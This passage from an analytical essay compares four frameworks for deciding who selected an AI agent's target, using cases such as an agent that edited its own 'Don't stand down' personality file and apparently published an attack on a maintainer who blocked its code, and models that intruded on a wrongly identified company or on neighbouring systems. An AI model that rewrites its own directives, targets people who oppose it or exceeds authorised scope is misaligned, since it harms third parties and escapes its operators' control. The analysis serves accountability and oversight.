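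The agent also had a personality file, which included "Don't stand down", "Push back when necessary" and a rule against being an asshole. If the operator wrote the first two lines, they could amount to a standing order to resist anyone who opposed the agent. That order would cover Shambaugh, but also almost anyone else who disagreed with the agent, and neither line mentioned publishing anything about such people.

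The agent could edit this file, however, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had been added. This is a problem for the permissive view, which depends on who set the criteria. If the agent wrote the line, it may have set the criterion that made Shambaugh a target, but nobody can tell without the file's editing history. Most likely, no person directed the post, and the agent added Shambaugh as a target because he was keeping its code from being accepted. If the operator ordered the post, the agent was carrying out an order of the *this one* kind.

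### Three kinds of unchosen object

These cases involve three ways for an agent to act on something that no person picked.

- **The wrong object for a right description.** The person's instructions were good enough to identify the target, but the agent acted on something else. Opus 4.7 did this when it mistook a real company for its fictional namesake.
- **The right object under a loose description.** The object fits what the person asked for, but the person never considered that object. The databases that Claude found inside the chosen organisations are examples.
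- **An object added by the agent's own subgoal.** The person's instructions don't cover the object, but the agent acts on it to achieve something else. The research model did this when it attacked its neighbours to look for the flag, and MJ Rathbun probably did it with Shambaugh.

These cases differ partly in whether the agent's object can be called a mistake. The designers of the Opus 4.7 test could say that the model attacked the wrong company. The spies couldn't say that a valuable database inside a company they had chosen was the wrong one, even if they had never heard of the database. An operator who hadn't ordered any post about a maintainer would object that the agent attacked a maintainer at all, not that it should have attacked a different one.

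The four views sort the three kinds differently. None of their authors designed a test for these cases, so the table extends them to software:

| View | Wrong object, right description | Right object, loose description | Object added by a subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | The agent failed to carry out a person's choice | The agent selected it, unless a person picked the group | The agent selected it |
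| ICRC | The agent selected it if a match determined which object it acted on | The agent selected it if it found a match | The agent selected it, though no user may have supplied a profile |
| Permissive view | The agent carried out a person's choice badly | The person selected it | The agent selected it |
| Sari | A person chose the intended object, and the agent misidentified it | A person chose the category, and the agent chose the object | The agent chose both the category and the object |

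The US test distinguishes mistaken identity from the other two kinds, because a person had picked a different object. But it doesn't distinguish a database inside a chosen company from a maintainer whom nobody had mentioned. The ICRC's test separates the three kinds least well. It depends on whether a match to a description determined the object, which can happen whether the description came from a person or from the agent.

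The permissive view works better here than it did with missiles. It distinguishes an object that fits a person's description from one that the agent added for its own reasons, and there are now real cases of this difference with software agents. However, under this view, a wrongly identified company and a correctly identified database both count as the result of a human choice.

Only Sari's approach distinguishes all three, because it separates who chose the category, who chose the object and who confirmed its identity. It also handles mixed cases. For example, Opus 4.7 widened the category from one machine to everything belonging to the company, then misidentified the company, so the agent was responsible for two steps that led to the intrusion.

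The distinction affects what would have prevented the harm. Checking the company's identity could have stopped Opus 4.7, and a list of approved databases would have left the spies in control of what Claude opened. But better identification wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, because the agent had already identified him correctly.
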